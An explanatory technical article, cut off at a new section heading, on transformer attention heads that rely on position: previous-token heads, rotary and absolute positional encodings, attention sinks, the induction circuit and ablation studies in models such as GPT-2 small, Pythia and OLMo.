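# Attention heads built on positional information: previous-token heads, positional heads and attention sinks

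## What an attention head can know about position

A transformer language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Attention heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one token to another. At each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. Many heads set these weights by content, for example by giving a pronoun information from the name it refers to. Others, called positional heads, set them mainly by position or distance, so their attention pattern hardly changes when the words change. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the token immediately before the current one, and some heads attend to tokens at another fixed distance. In many models, a large share of attention goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink.

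### One head, step by step

Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that word), every layer adds its output to it, and later layers read the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

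$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query at position $i$ encodes what that token looks for, the key at position $j$ what that token offers to be matched, and the value what it passes on. The attention score is the product of query and key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a query. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many coordinates grow large and push the next step, the softmax, to its extremes, where training stalls.

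A model that learns to predict the next token must not read that token in advance. The causal mask prevents this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j > i$. A softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}} \quad (j \le i), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The model adds this output to the residual stream at position $i$. Since each token's weights sum to one, a head must attend somewhere even when no token is useful to it. Elhage and colleagues also stress that which token a head reads from is separable from what it reads there. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine the source token, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves from it. So a head with a purely positional pattern can still move content, and a previous-token head typically does, copying information about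 the preceding word, whatever that word is.

### Why order needs a source

The score formula has no term for order. If there is no mask and $x_i$ carries only the identity of the word, the query at "bites" is compared with the same three keys in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The scores and values are therefore the same too, and the head's output at "bites" is identical in both sentences.

*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the general theorem. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$ and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders rows. Then

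$$\text{SelfAttention}(PX) = P \cdot \text{SelfAttention}(X)$$

Reordering the input tokens with a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the queries and keys in the same way, so the score matrix $S$ becomes $PSP^\top$. The softmax acts on each row separately, so its output is reordered in the same way. The values become $PV$, and because $P^\top P = I$, the head's output is the original output with its rows reordered. The feed-forward layers act on each token separately, so stacking more layers does not add information about position.

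Removing the positional signal makes predictions much worse when a model has no causal mask. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models to fill in blanked-out words. The model with a learned vector for each position reached a perplexity of 4.06 (roughly, the number of equally likely words it is choosing between), while the model without any positional signal stayed at 147.18.

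### Absolute positional embeddings

The oldest remedy is to add a vector $p_i$ for each position to the word's embedding $e_i$ at the input, so that $x_i = e_i + p_i$. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sines and cosines of different wavelengths:

$$p_{i,2m} = \sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2m/d}}\right), \qquad p_{i,2m+1} = \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2m/d}}\right)$$

They also tried vectors that the model learns in training, with nearly identical results, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned ones. For a head in the first layer, with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ and the scaling left out, the score splits into four terms:

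$$(e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

*Momentum Attention* (2026) derives this split for sinusoidal vectors in the simple case where $M$ drops out. The last term doesn't depend on the words, so a head in which it outweighs the others has the same attention pattern on every text. In the simple case, this term is a sum of cosines, one for each frequency, of that frequency times $i - j$. It therefore depends only on the relative offset, the number of positions between the attending and the attended token, and it peaks at offset zero.

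To peak at offset one instead, the head needs an $M$ that shifts the match by one place. Such a matrix exists for sinusoids because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, each step along the sequence rotates the position vector, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can undo that rotation. Learned vectors are not guaranteed to have this structure, though training can produce it. A head that favours the first token needs only a $p_1$ whose key scores highly against almost every query.

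Learned embeddings also have no vector for any position beyond the training length, as Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) note in *Train Short, Test Long*.

### Rotary positional encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary positional encoding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. RoPE acts only on the queries and keys inside every attention layer and adds nothing to the input. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

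The method cuts each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the notation of Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, slightly adapted, pair number $m$ has the rotary frequency $g_m$ and the rotation $\rho$:

$$g_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d}, \qquad \rho(\phi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{pmatrix}$$

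with $m$ running from 1 to $d/2$, where $d$ is now the length of the query. The query at position $i$ turns by $i g_m$ and the key at position $j$ by $j g_m$. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so in the score the two positions survive only as a difference:

$$\sum_m \left(\rho(i g_m)\, q_i^{(m)}\right)^{\!\top} \rho(j g_m)\, k_j^{(m)} = \sum_m q_i^{(m)\top} \rho\big((j-i)\, g_m\big)\, k_j^{(m)}$$

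EleutherAI's explanatory post *Rotary Embeddings* gives the geometric reason. If both tokens move ten places to the right, their vectors turn by the same extra angle, so the angle between them and their dot product stay the same.

The frequencies cover a wide range. The fastest pair turns 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, so a shift of one place changes its contribution a great deal. The slowest pair turns about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so the distance between two words has almost no effect on how well they match. However, the fastest pair completes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens, so by itself it barely distinguishes a token one place back from a token seven places back. A head has to combine several pairs to single out one offset in a long text.

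Su and colleagues cite as an advantage of RoPE that the dependence between tokens decays with distance. Barbero and colleagues dispute that this happens in general. The decay appears when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, but disappears when the vectors are random. They also prove that for any query and any offset, there is a key that makes the attention score peak at that offset. By their argument, a RoPE head can favour a distant offset as well as a near one, depending on the $W_Q$ and $W_K$ it learns in training.

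RoPE multiplies offset and content together, whereas absolute embeddings add them. A RoPE head can therefore have a fixed positional pattern only if its queries and keys hardly vary from word to word, at least in the pairs of dimensions that matter. Absolute position also cancels out of the formula, so the rotations don't distinguish the first token from later ones. An attention sink on the first token of a RoPE model must therefore depend on some other signal.

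Press and colleagues propose ALiBi, which replaces position vectors and rotations with a penalty subtracted from each attention score. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the two tokens.

### The causal mask as a source of order

The causal mask hides later tokens, but it also breaks the symmetry between positions. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) contains an early proof that, with a causal mask, reordering the input tokens does not simply reorder attention's outputs. The first token is the only one that can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of exactly one. The second token divides its attention between two tokens, and the hundredth among a hundred. The mask is therefore one possible source of the missing position information.

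The causal mask provides information about word order only indirectly, however. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) considers what happens to the output at the fourth token when the first two tokens trade places. Without a mask, the output does not change. With a mask, it still does not change in the first layer, because the fourth token averages over the same set of words as before. But the two swapped tokens now have different predecessors, so their own outputs change, and the fourth token can pick up that change from the second layer onwards. Models with no explicit positional encoding, usually called NoPE models, can get word order only in this way. Haviv and colleagues nonetheless trained one with 1.3 billion parameters to a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 with learned positional embeddings.

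### Three patterns on a grid

Researchers usually display a head's attention weights as a grid with one row for each attending token and one column for each attended token. For "The cat sat on the mat", split into six tokens, the grid is six by six, and the causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero.

The attention pattern of a previous-token head is a line just below the diagonal. "Cat" attends to "The", "sat" to "cat", and so on down to "mat", which attends to the second "the". The first token has no predecessor, so it can only attend to itself. Barbero and colleagues define the ideal case by $a_{i,i-1} > 1 - \epsilon$ for an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. Real heads fall short of this to varying degrees, and each study sets its own threshold.

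A head with offset three produces a parallel line lower down. "On" attends to "The", the second "the" to "cat", and "mat" to "sat". The tokens in the first three rows have no token three places back, so their attention weight must go elsewhere.

An attention sink instead appears as a bright vertical stripe, because all six rows put much of their weight in the first column. The attended token's absolute position stays the same, while its offset from the current token differs in every row (zero for "The", five for "mat"). On short texts, this pattern overlaps with attention to the previous token. In the second row, for example, the previous token is also the first token, so longer inputs are needed to tell the two patterns apart.

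### Reading, analysing and intervening

The easiest evidence to get is the grid of attention weights, which shows where the weight went on the texts examined but not whether position was the reason. English adjectives mostly stand right before their nouns, so a head that matches nouns with adjectives will put much of its weight just below the diagonal. Running the model on random tokens helps to distinguish such a head from a positional one. A bright cell also doesn't prove that the head moved anything, because a large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether high attention scores express a meaningful preference is still debated.

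With absolute embeddings, one can also analyse the weights directly, computing $p_i^\top M p_j$ for every pair of positions to see which positions the head would favour before any text comes in. Elhage and colleagues did this kind of weight analysis on models with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. They note that scores are not comparable between different queries, and that one head may have a weight of zero somewhere only because another head already performs the same function. In deeper layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, so the four-term formula no longer covers the whole input.

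Both methods only observe the model. Learning what it depends on requires an intervention, which means changing a component or a signal and measuring the effect. The standard intervention is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component. Haviv and colleagues both observed and intervened on their model without position encodings. They trained a small classifier to predict each token's position from the residual stream, and by the middle layers it did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. To find out whether the model used this information, they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, and the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model relies on order, but not quite that it relies on the absolute position the classifier had found, since shuffling destroys every other kind of order as well.

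Ablation can understate or overstate a head's importance. If another head compensates, the loss barely changes even though the ablated head was contributing. If the replacement value is unlike anything later layers received in training, the loss may jump for reasons that have little to do with the head's function. The result also depends on whether the experimenter alters a trained model or trains a new one. The small difference between 13.10 and 13.05 shows that a causal model can learn to work without a positional encoding, but it gives no reason to expect that a model trained with one would still work if it were removed.

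For any head with one of these patterns, we need to know how researchers identified it and what fails without the positional signal. How to test for these failures depends on where the signal enters the model. In GPT-2, an experimenter can overwrite a single position vector at the input and trace the effects through the later layers. A RoPE model has no such vector, so the experimenter must change the rotations inside the attention layers or move the tokens.

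## The previous-token head inside the induction circuit of two-layer models

The name "Dursley" appears several times at the start of the first Harry Potter book. Suppose a tokenizer splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley". When a later sentence reaches "Mr D", a good guess for the next token is "urs", because "urs" followed "D" last time. An induction head produces this guess by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

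An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the two together form the induction circuit. Elhage and colleagues discovered the circuit in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then followed induction heads through the training of 34 models. It argues that these heads may account for most in-context learning, which it defines as a model predicting tokens better the further it gets into a text.

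### From "D" to "urs" in two layers

In the text "Mr D urs ley ... Mr D", the previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds a copy of that earlier token to the current token's residual stream. "D" receives a copy of "Mr", "urs" a copy of "D", and "ley" a copy of "urs". The copy passes through the head's value and output matrices, so it lies in different directions from the current token's own embedding. Later layers can therefore read "this token is urs" and "the token before it was D" separately.

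In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the final "D" from that token's identity and its keys from the previous-token head's copies. The key at the first "urs" contains "D", so it matches the query and the head attends to "urs". The head's values carry each token's identity, so it moves "urs" to the final "D", and the model raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

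In this circuit, the previous-token head influences the prediction only through the keys of the later induction head, an arrangement known as key composition. It changes where the induction head attends but not what information it moves. If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, and the induction heads in the original two-layer model attend to the special token at the start of the text, which has little effect.

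Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and its output must make the attended token more likely. The tokens are random so that a head that has only learned which words tend to follow a given word in English would fail the test.

### The weight products

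Write $W_{OV}^{(1)} = W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)}$ for what the first-layer head does to a token it attends to. If it gives all its weight to the preceding token, the residual stream after the first layer is

$$x'_j = x_j + W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}$$

With $M^{(2)} = W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)}$ for the second-layer head, and the scaling left out, its attention score splits into four terms:

$$x_i'^{\top} M^{(2)} x'_j = x_i^\top M^{(2)} x_j + x_i^\top M^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1} + \big(W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{i-1}\big)^{\!\top} M^{(2)} x_j + \big(W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{i-1}\big)^{\!\top} M^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} x_{j-1}$$

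The first term compares the two tokens themselves. The second compares the current token with the one *before* the attended token, and this is the term that induction needs. To see what it does to words, collect all token embeddings as the columns of a matrix $W_E$ and form

$$C = W_E^\top M^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$$

This matrix has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry for the pair $(a, b)$ is how much a current token $a$ raises the attention score of any position right after $b$. An induction head needs large values on the diagonal, where $a$ and $b$ are the same token. A second matrix, $W_U W_{OV}^{(2)} W_E$, describes how attending to a token affects the prediction, where $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. This matrix also needs large values on the diagonal, so that attending to "urs" makes "urs" more likely.

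Both matrices are too large to read entry by entry, so the analysis of the original two-layer model summarized them by their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices, which is good evidence of matching and copying. However, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still fail to match some individual words.

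None of this explains how the first-layer head finds the preceding token. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give an explicit construction for a model with absolute positional embeddings. They let a single matrix play the role of both the query and the key matrix and set it to

$$M^{(1)} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

Their position vectors are random and have many coordinates, so any two of them are nearly orthogonal. The product $p_i^\top M^{(1)} p_j$ is then about one when $j = i - 1$ and about zero otherwise, and the word embeddings contribute almost nothing. The second-layer matrix has the same form, with $e_k$ for the embedding of word $k$:

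$$M^{(2)} = \sum_k e_k \big(W_{OV}^{(1)} e_k\big)^{\!\top}$$

It pairs each word with its own copy, as the previous-token head writes it.

At the 256th token, a score of one for the preceding token and zero for the other 255 gives the preceding token an attention weight of only about 1%. Multiplying the matrix by ten raises that weight to about 99%, so the head needs large matrix entries as well as the right pattern. Bietti and colleagues mention this rescaling.

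Training produces much the same matrix. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions, and multiplied its first-layer query and key matrices by all the token and position embeddings. The largest values lay just below the diagonal of the position-by-position block, so the weights alone show that this head attends by position.

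A model can show induction behaviour without a previous-token head if its residual stream contains position vectors. A first-layer head can attend from the later "D" to the earlier one and copy the earlier token's position vector, and a second-layer head can then attend to the position after it. A RoPE model can't use this method because it adds no position vectors to the residual stream.

### Why one attention layer falls short

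In a single layer, the attention score from the final "D" to "urs" depends on those two tokens and their positions, not on the token before "urs". The score is therefore the same whether "urs" follows "D" or "K", provided "urs" and the final "D" are in the same positions. The circuit needs a key that depends on both "urs" and the token before it, but an ordinary first layer computes each key from a single token.

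One-layer models can still learn a partial substitute for induction. A head can learn from its training data that "urs" plausibly follows "D", then attend from "D" to any "urs" in the text and copy it. This fails when the text pairs tokens in a way the head did not learn in training.

Bietti and colleagues measured the gap between one-layer and two-layer transformers on sequences of 256 characters, generated from the letter statistics of a Shakespeare text. Within a sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, but that successor changed from one sequence to the next. From the second occurrence of a trigger onwards, a one-layer transformer predicted the successor correctly about 55% of the time. A two-layer transformer reached 95% when the triggers also varied between sequences, and over 99% when they stayed the same.

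### Smeared keys

If the obstacle in one-layer models is the key, then giving each key some information about the preceding token should remove it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, every head $h$ has one extra learned number $\alpha^h$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a mixing proportion between zero and one:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\, k^h_{j-1}$$

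Suppose the query at "D" has a dot product of $m$ with the key of an earlier "D" and zero with all other keys. After mixing, the earlier "D" gets a score of $\sigma m$ and the "urs" after it gets $(1-\sigma)m$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, "urs" scores three times as high as "D", and the head performs induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

In ordinary models with more than one layer, in-context learning appears abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. It rises from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4 while the model trains on roughly its 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth token, and induction heads form in the same window. One-layer models never go through this change. After the change, the model is much better at predicting "leys" in the Harry Potter paragraph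 when "The Dursleys" has appeared earlier, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

With smeared keys, one-layer models also go through the phase change, and models with two or more layers go through it earlier in training. Because this is an intervention, it is stronger evidence than the observation that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. It also isolates the part of the previous-token head that matters for induction, since the smeared key supplies only a shifted key. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large gain in in-context learning, and that other mechanisms may contribute. KV shifting attention, a 2024 design, builds on the same idea but shifts values as well as keys.

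Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, this eliminated nearly all in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, and it removed the second head of the circuit, not the previous-token head.

### Removing previous-token heads from Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed the first part of the circuit from three much larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters each. OLMoE has seven billion but uses about one billion for any given token. In each model, Xu identified the heads that attend to the preceding token more strongly than to any other standard target and pass a selectivity threshold, then set all their outputs to zero.

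The test consisted of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair A B and ended with a second A, and the model's prediction counted as correct if its most likely next token was B. As a control, Xu reports the accuracy after removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random heads removed instead |
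|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result is in the direction the induction circuit predicts, but the baselines are very low. Out of 2,000 sequences, the intact models answered 81, 20 and 96 correctly. That is still far above chance, which is about one in ten thousand because B came from a pool of 9,900 tokens. The few correct answers therefore came from some real mechanism, and in these runs the models lost almost all of them when the previous-token heads were removed.

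A fall from 1% to zero could reflect a large or a small loss of induction ability across ordinary text. Even with nothing removed, the models failed on at least 95% of the sequences, so the test covers only the small set of cases in which induction produced the correct answer. The score also counts only the top answer. An induction head might raise the probability of B in most sequences without making it the most likely token, and the score would not register a change in those cases.

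The control also has weaknesses. In OLMoE, removing random heads already cuts accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%, so the previous-token heads stand out clearly only in the other two models. For all three models, the control figures are identical to those in Xu's table for a different ablation, which removes three or four induction heads. A matched control for eight or nine heads in other layers would be a separate run, and Xu doesn't explain why the figures match. The effect of random removal also varies widely in Pythia 1B, so a single random draw is weak evidence of what removing a typical set of heads would do. In a related test, one random choice of heads *raised* the model's accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%, and eight further choices gave results between 0.65% and 28.30%. Xu could not find a consistent cause.

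How well the name "previous-token head" fits the removed heads depends on how selectivity is measured. Xu defines selectivity as the attention weight on the preceding token divided by an equal share among the other tokens. In a text of 256 tokens this ratio can't exceed 255, yet the strongest head in Pythia 1B, L3H5 (head 5 of layer 3, counting from zero), is reported at 98 million. The divisor must in practice be the average weight that the other tokens actually receive, which is tiny for a sharply focused head. By that measure, a head can pass the threshold of 100 with only about 28% of its attention on the preceding token. L3H5 is certainly a previous-token head, like L4H11 in GPT-2 small, but some of the other removed heads may focus much less sharply on the preceding token.

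The order of the layers matters because a head can only affect the keys of heads in later layers. In OLMo, the most selective previous-token head is in layer 11, but the two induction heads that account for nearly all of the effect are in layers 2 and 4. Any contribution to their keys must therefore come from the weaker previous-token heads in the first layers. In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads belong to both the previous-token set and the induction set, and removing them directly damages the second half of the circuit. Pythia 1B is the cleanest case of the three because its two sets don't overlap and L3H5 comes before all three of its main induction heads, which are in layers 4 and 7.

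Even there, the result doesn't show that the ablation lowered accuracy by changing the induction heads' keys. Previous-token heads probably help with other things, such as recognising words that span several tokens, and Xu reports only induction accuracy for this ablation. A more direct test would measure whether the induction heads stopped attending to B when the previous-token heads were ablated, and whether restoring only the induction heads' keys brought back the correct answers.

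Removing a single previous-token head often has little effect, probably because models have several that can stand in for one another. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters and a higher baseline of 16.1%, Xu found that removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered performance by at most one percentage point, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by five to ten.

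Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in a small model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct answer is 0. Three first-layer heads became previous-token heads. Any one of them alone was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance, and several previous-token heads fed into several induction heads.

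The second layer was redundant in the same way. Its strongest induction head reached 98% accuracy alone, and the other heads reached about 98% without it. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against judging a head only by the effect of removing it. Xu avoids this error by removing all the previous-token heads at once.

### How training builds the head

Although a previous-token head has a simple attention pattern, most of the evidence from small models suggests that they do not learn it before the induction head.

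A calculation with three numbers shows why the circuit as a whole appears so suddenly. Let $a$ be the strength of the previous-token head, $b$ that of the matching in the second layer and $c$ that of the copying to the output, and suppose the model succeeds only when their product is one. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\, bc$$

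If $b$ and $c$ start close to zero, $a$ hardly changes, and the same is true of the other two. The loss stays on a plateau until all three have grown enough to speed each other up, and then it drops quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at one, the equation becomes $da/dt = 1 - a$, and $a$ approaches its final value without a plateau.

Singh and colleagues use a vector version of this model, then do the equivalent in a real transformer. Their method, clamping, holds part of the network's computation at its ideal form throughout training while the rest learns. Without clamping, their network first learned to choose at random between the two labels in the sequence. It then improved suddenly, over about 200,000 training steps, and ended at 99.99% accuracy.

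They first fixed the attention pattern of one first-layer head so that it always attended to the preceding token. The loss still improved suddenly, with a curve of much the same shape. When they also supplied that head's copying step, and kept the copy separate from the token's own information, the sudden improvement shortened to about 75,000 steps. When they supplied everything except the copying from the induction head to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When they supplied only that final copying, the loss plateaued briefly and then improved quickly over about 50,000 steps. The decline became nearly smooth when they supplied the first-layer operation as well, which left the network to learn only the match between queries and keys. They conclude that the whole first-layer operation, the matching and the final copying interact.

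This helps to explain an apparent disagreement between the smeared-key experiment and that of Singh and colleagues. Smeared keys made induction appear earlier, whereas a perfect previous-token pattern made little difference to the learning curve. A smeared key already contains the preceding token in a form that the query can match. A correct attention pattern only determines where the first head reads, so the model still has to learn to write that information into the residual stream and to pick it up in the second layer's keys.

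Bietti and colleagues studied the order in which the matrices of a simplified two-layer model learn, using fixed random embeddings. They froze some matrices at their starting values for the first 300 steps and checked which of the others could learn. The second layer's output matrix had to learn first. It could learn the correct associations even while attention was spread evenly over the text, because the right answer is always somewhere in the text and so contributes to the average. While it was frozen, the query and key matrices learned nothing.

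The second attention layer was easier to train with the first frozen than the first was with the second frozen, so the model learned the previous-token matrix last. That matrix also learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, probably because a trigger usually first appears early in the text, and one correct copy there is enough for the induction head to find it later.

Muşat and colleagues explain how a model can learn to match against copies that the first layer isn't yet making. Their model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels and must then supply the label of one item. An untrained first layer averages over all tokens so far. Because of the causal mask, the label of the third pair averages over six tokens and the label of the fourth over eight. The third item therefore makes up one sixth of the average at its own label and one eighth at the next label. This small difference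 is enough for the second layer to start matching items with their labels, and a NoPE model has no other signal to start from. Once the matching works, the training pressure on the first layer to attend to the preceding token becomes strong, and the previous-token pattern emerges quickly.

They prove that the output part always emerges first, followed by matching and then previous-token attention. The output part takes time proportional to the number of pairs, $N$, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling $N$ makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that all inputs are orthogonal to each other and that only three numbers can change. Experiments support the last assumption. When all 19 relevant numbers could change, only these three grew large, and training them alone gave almost the same curves.

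It is less clear whether large models follow this order. In Xu's 124-million-parameter model, trained on web text, five induction heads developed a varied, content-dependent output after an average of 840 training steps, and nine previous-token heads did so after an average of 1,556. But the earliest heads in both groups reached this point at step 800, and varied output is only an indirect sign that a head has acquired its attention pattern. A previous-token head is also directly useful on real text, because the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so it could be worth learning before any induction head exists. In the three larger models, both kinds of head formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, too early and too close together for Xu's figures to show which came first.

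### Matching more than one token

The basic circuit compares a single token, which is often ambiguous. The Harry Potter paragraph also contains the name Dudley. If the tokenizer splits it into "D", "ud" and "ley", the final "D" of "Mr D" matches both "urs" and "ud", because each follows a "D". The preceding word would distinguish them, since "Mr" came before "Dursley" and "called" came before "Dudley".

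A circuit can use that word if the first layer also has a head with offset two. The key at "urs" then contains both "D", from one place back, and "Mr", from two places back. On the query side, the previous-token head has already copied "Mr" into the final "D". The second-layer head can add up two comparisons:

$$s_{ij} = c \cdot [\,w_i = w_{j-1}\,] + c \cdot [\,w_{i-1} = w_{j-2}\,]$$

Here $w_i$ is the word at position $i$, each bracket equals one if the words in it are the same and zero otherwise, and $c$ is the strength of a match. "Urs" scores $2c$ and "ud" scores $c$, so after the softmax "urs" gets $e^c$ times as much attention as "ud". With $c = 3$ that is about 20 times as much, and the head attends almost only to the longer match. With $c = 0.5$ the factor is about 1.6, and the head blends the continuations of longer and shorter matches. Each further offset adds another comparison,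 which lets the circuit match sequences of three or more tokens (n-grams).

The first-layer head in the original two-layer model attended mainly to the preceding token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two places back. Other two-layer models developed a head that attended more than one token back. Heads dedicated to the token two places back seem to be less common than previous-token heads, possibly because deeper models can get the same information by chaining previous-token heads. One head copies information from the preceding token, and a head in the next layer reads that copy from the position before its own, so the information moves two places without either head attending more than one token back.

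The first token in a text has no previous token, so the previous-token head can only attend to that token itself. In a text that begins with "D urs ley", the head therefore adds a copy of "D" to both "D" and "urs". When "D" comes up again, the keys at the first two positions match it equally well. In the idealised circuit, the induction head splits its attention equally between "urs" and the first "D", which makes the model more likely to predict a second "D" in a row. A BOS token at the start prevents this, because BOS is then the token that receives a copy of itself, and it doesn't recur in the text to match that copy.

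## How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

GPT-2 small is a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Experiments on the trained model suggest that its main previous-token heads rely on the causal mask, on a position signal that earlier layers have rewritten, and to some extent on which words the text contains. This differs from Bietti and colleagues' construction, in which a matrix pairs each position vector with the one before it. A head in GPT-2 small could use such a matrix, because the model has a learned position vector for each of its 1,024 positions.

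### Which heads attend to the previous token

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To do this, the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. Two induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, help with this, so the researchers searched for the previous-token heads that feed the induction heads' keys.

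Path patching changes one connection between two components and leaves the rest of the model alone. The researchers ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They took one head's output from the second run and fed it only into the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell, the head contributed to it through this connection. L4H11 and L2H2 had the largest effects.

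These sentences all follow a few templates, so Wang and colleagues also tested the heads on random tokens. They sampled 100 tokens, repeated the sequence once, and averaged the attention weights just below the diagonal:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,i-1}$$

L4H11 and L2H2 had the highest scores of the model's 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers).

Removing the two heads also hurt performance, measured as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the final softmax. This difference averages 3.56 in the full model. Wang and colleagues kept only the 26 heads in their proposed circuit and replaced the output of all other heads with averages. In this reduced model, removing L2H2 left a difference of 2.28, removing L4H11 left 1.75, and removing both left 1.31. The exact size of these drops is unclear because the main text implies a starting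 value of about 3.10 for the circuit, while the table of removals implies 2.62. On either figure, removing both heads reduces the circuit's preference for "Mary" by at least half.

Later studies describe these heads the same way. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) finds that the two heads keep their previous-token role on prompts in which both names occur twice. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks the output of attention layers into separate features and labels L4H11 a previous-token head based on all the features it examines for that head.

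Adam Yedidia used a much looser criterion in a 2023 forum post. He averaged every diagonal of each head's attention grid and counted a head if the diagonal for the previous token had the highest average. By this test, 69 of the 144 heads qualify. He then ranked them by how much attention the second-strongest diagonal gets relative to the strongest:

| Head | Second-strongest diagonal relative to the previous-token diagonal |
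|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.01 |
| L5H6 | 0.18 |
| L2H2 | 0.33 |
| L3H3 | 0.33 |
| L2H4 | 0.46 |
| L1H0 | 0.47 |

L4H11 is far more selective than any other head. The values for the remaining heads rise gradually, so any cut-off between previous-token heads and the rest is arbitrary.

The ratio compares only two diagonals, and a long text has hundreds, so the value for L3H3 can't support Yedidia's conclusion that the head gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, directly measured the share of attention that heads give the previous token in repeated random sequences. They describe L1H0 and three other heads as always attending one position back, but in their table the four heads' shares range from 18% for L1H0 to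 33%.

### Blurring the position vectors

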